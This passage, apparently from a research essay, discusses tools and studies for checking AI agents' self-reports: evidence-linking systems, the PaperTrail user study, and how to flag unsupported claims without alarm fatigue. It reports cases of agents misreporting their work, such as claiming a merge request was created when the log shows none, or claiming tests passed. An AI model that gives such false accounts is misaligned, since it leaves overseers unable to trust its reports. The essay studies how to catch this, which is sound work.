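The missing record in the third row resembles a case Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, in which an agent reported creating a request to merge its changes into a project. The log contained eleven commands inspecting an automatic check, but none creating the request.

### What evidence links can and cannot do

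Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe several 2026 systems that connect claims to evidence. LEDGER builds a graph linking an agent's claims to its records, and HANSEL picks out evidence from a web agent's history for the user to check. When an agent writes a claim, TRACER stores the tool result behind it.

Making the links automatically is difficult. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, simple rules, such as searching the log for a file that the claim named, settled only 45 per cent of the claims. Most of the others went to a language model, which accepted many claims that a person rejected. If a display based its links on the model's answers, some unsupported claims would look supported.

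A correct link can also mislead. For the website that an agent called "deployed and healthy", a link to the health check would have shown the user a real result for the wrong version. Users would have to notice the version or the time themselves, unless the software compared them automatically.

A link also adds little if it leads to more text by the same agent. When the browsing agent miscounted the items in the shopping cart, a link to the cart would have let a supervisor see the mistake, which the agent's own description would have repeated.

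Tests of whether links help users spot wrong answers have had mixed results. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test, people who could follow links to screenshots and text caught no more of the agent's wrong answers than people with the ordinary interface. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed links with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers.

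In the ordinary interface, participants could click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the passage it came from. PaperTrail split the answer into claims and matched them to claims and evidence in the papers. It also used red cards to list relevant claims the answer had left out. Each participant used both interfaces, one for each draft.

| Average result | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
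| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, where 1 means leaving the draft unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but those in reliance and confidence were not. People trusted the model less when using PaperTrail but did not change measurably more of its text.

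Lack of time is a plausible reason. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot was slow. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one said it made them rely on the AI more. Some also found the screen cluttered. A researcher who checks a paper over several days might use the evidence differently.

The measure of reliance is also crude because it counts how many words a person changed, but not whether the original words were wrong. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the same score as someone who never reads the draft. One participant asked questions to check the chatbot's answers, then left the text unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the finished drafts, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove errors.

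The lower trust is hard to interpret. It may have been an appropriate response to weak answers. But a short answer about four long papers must leave something out, and a list of red cards could make even a good answer look poor.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues analysed results from 26 people, after excluding 12 others who finished the study but had rushed, entered gibberish or been held up by delays. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in reliance. It also compared detailed links with ordinary ones, so it does not show that links are useless.

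### Too many marks

Every mark takes some of the supervisor's attention, and if marks often flag harmless gaps, people will learn to ignore them, as they do false alarms. The NRC recommends grading alerts by how soon the operator must act, and sending some to maintenance staff instead of the control room. For example, a backup sensor that fails when nothing else is wrong may need a repair order but not an alarm.

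Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which of an agent's actions had no counterpart in its plan. By their measure, 87 per cent of actions in the coding sessions had none, partly because plans are much shorter than logs. Marking all the unmatched actions would flag about 50 of the 59 in a typical session, and few users would examine each one.

A narrower rule, marking only hard-to-undo commands such as deleting a whole folder, would produce far fewer marks. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 logged actions matched a pattern for such commands, which is about one action in 310, or one for every five sessions. But this rule would leave a false claim that the tests had passed unmarked.

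To help catch false claims, the software could mark only claimed outcomes that have no logged check. A typical self-report makes four claims, and about a third of all claims describe outcomes, so this would usually add at most one or two marks.
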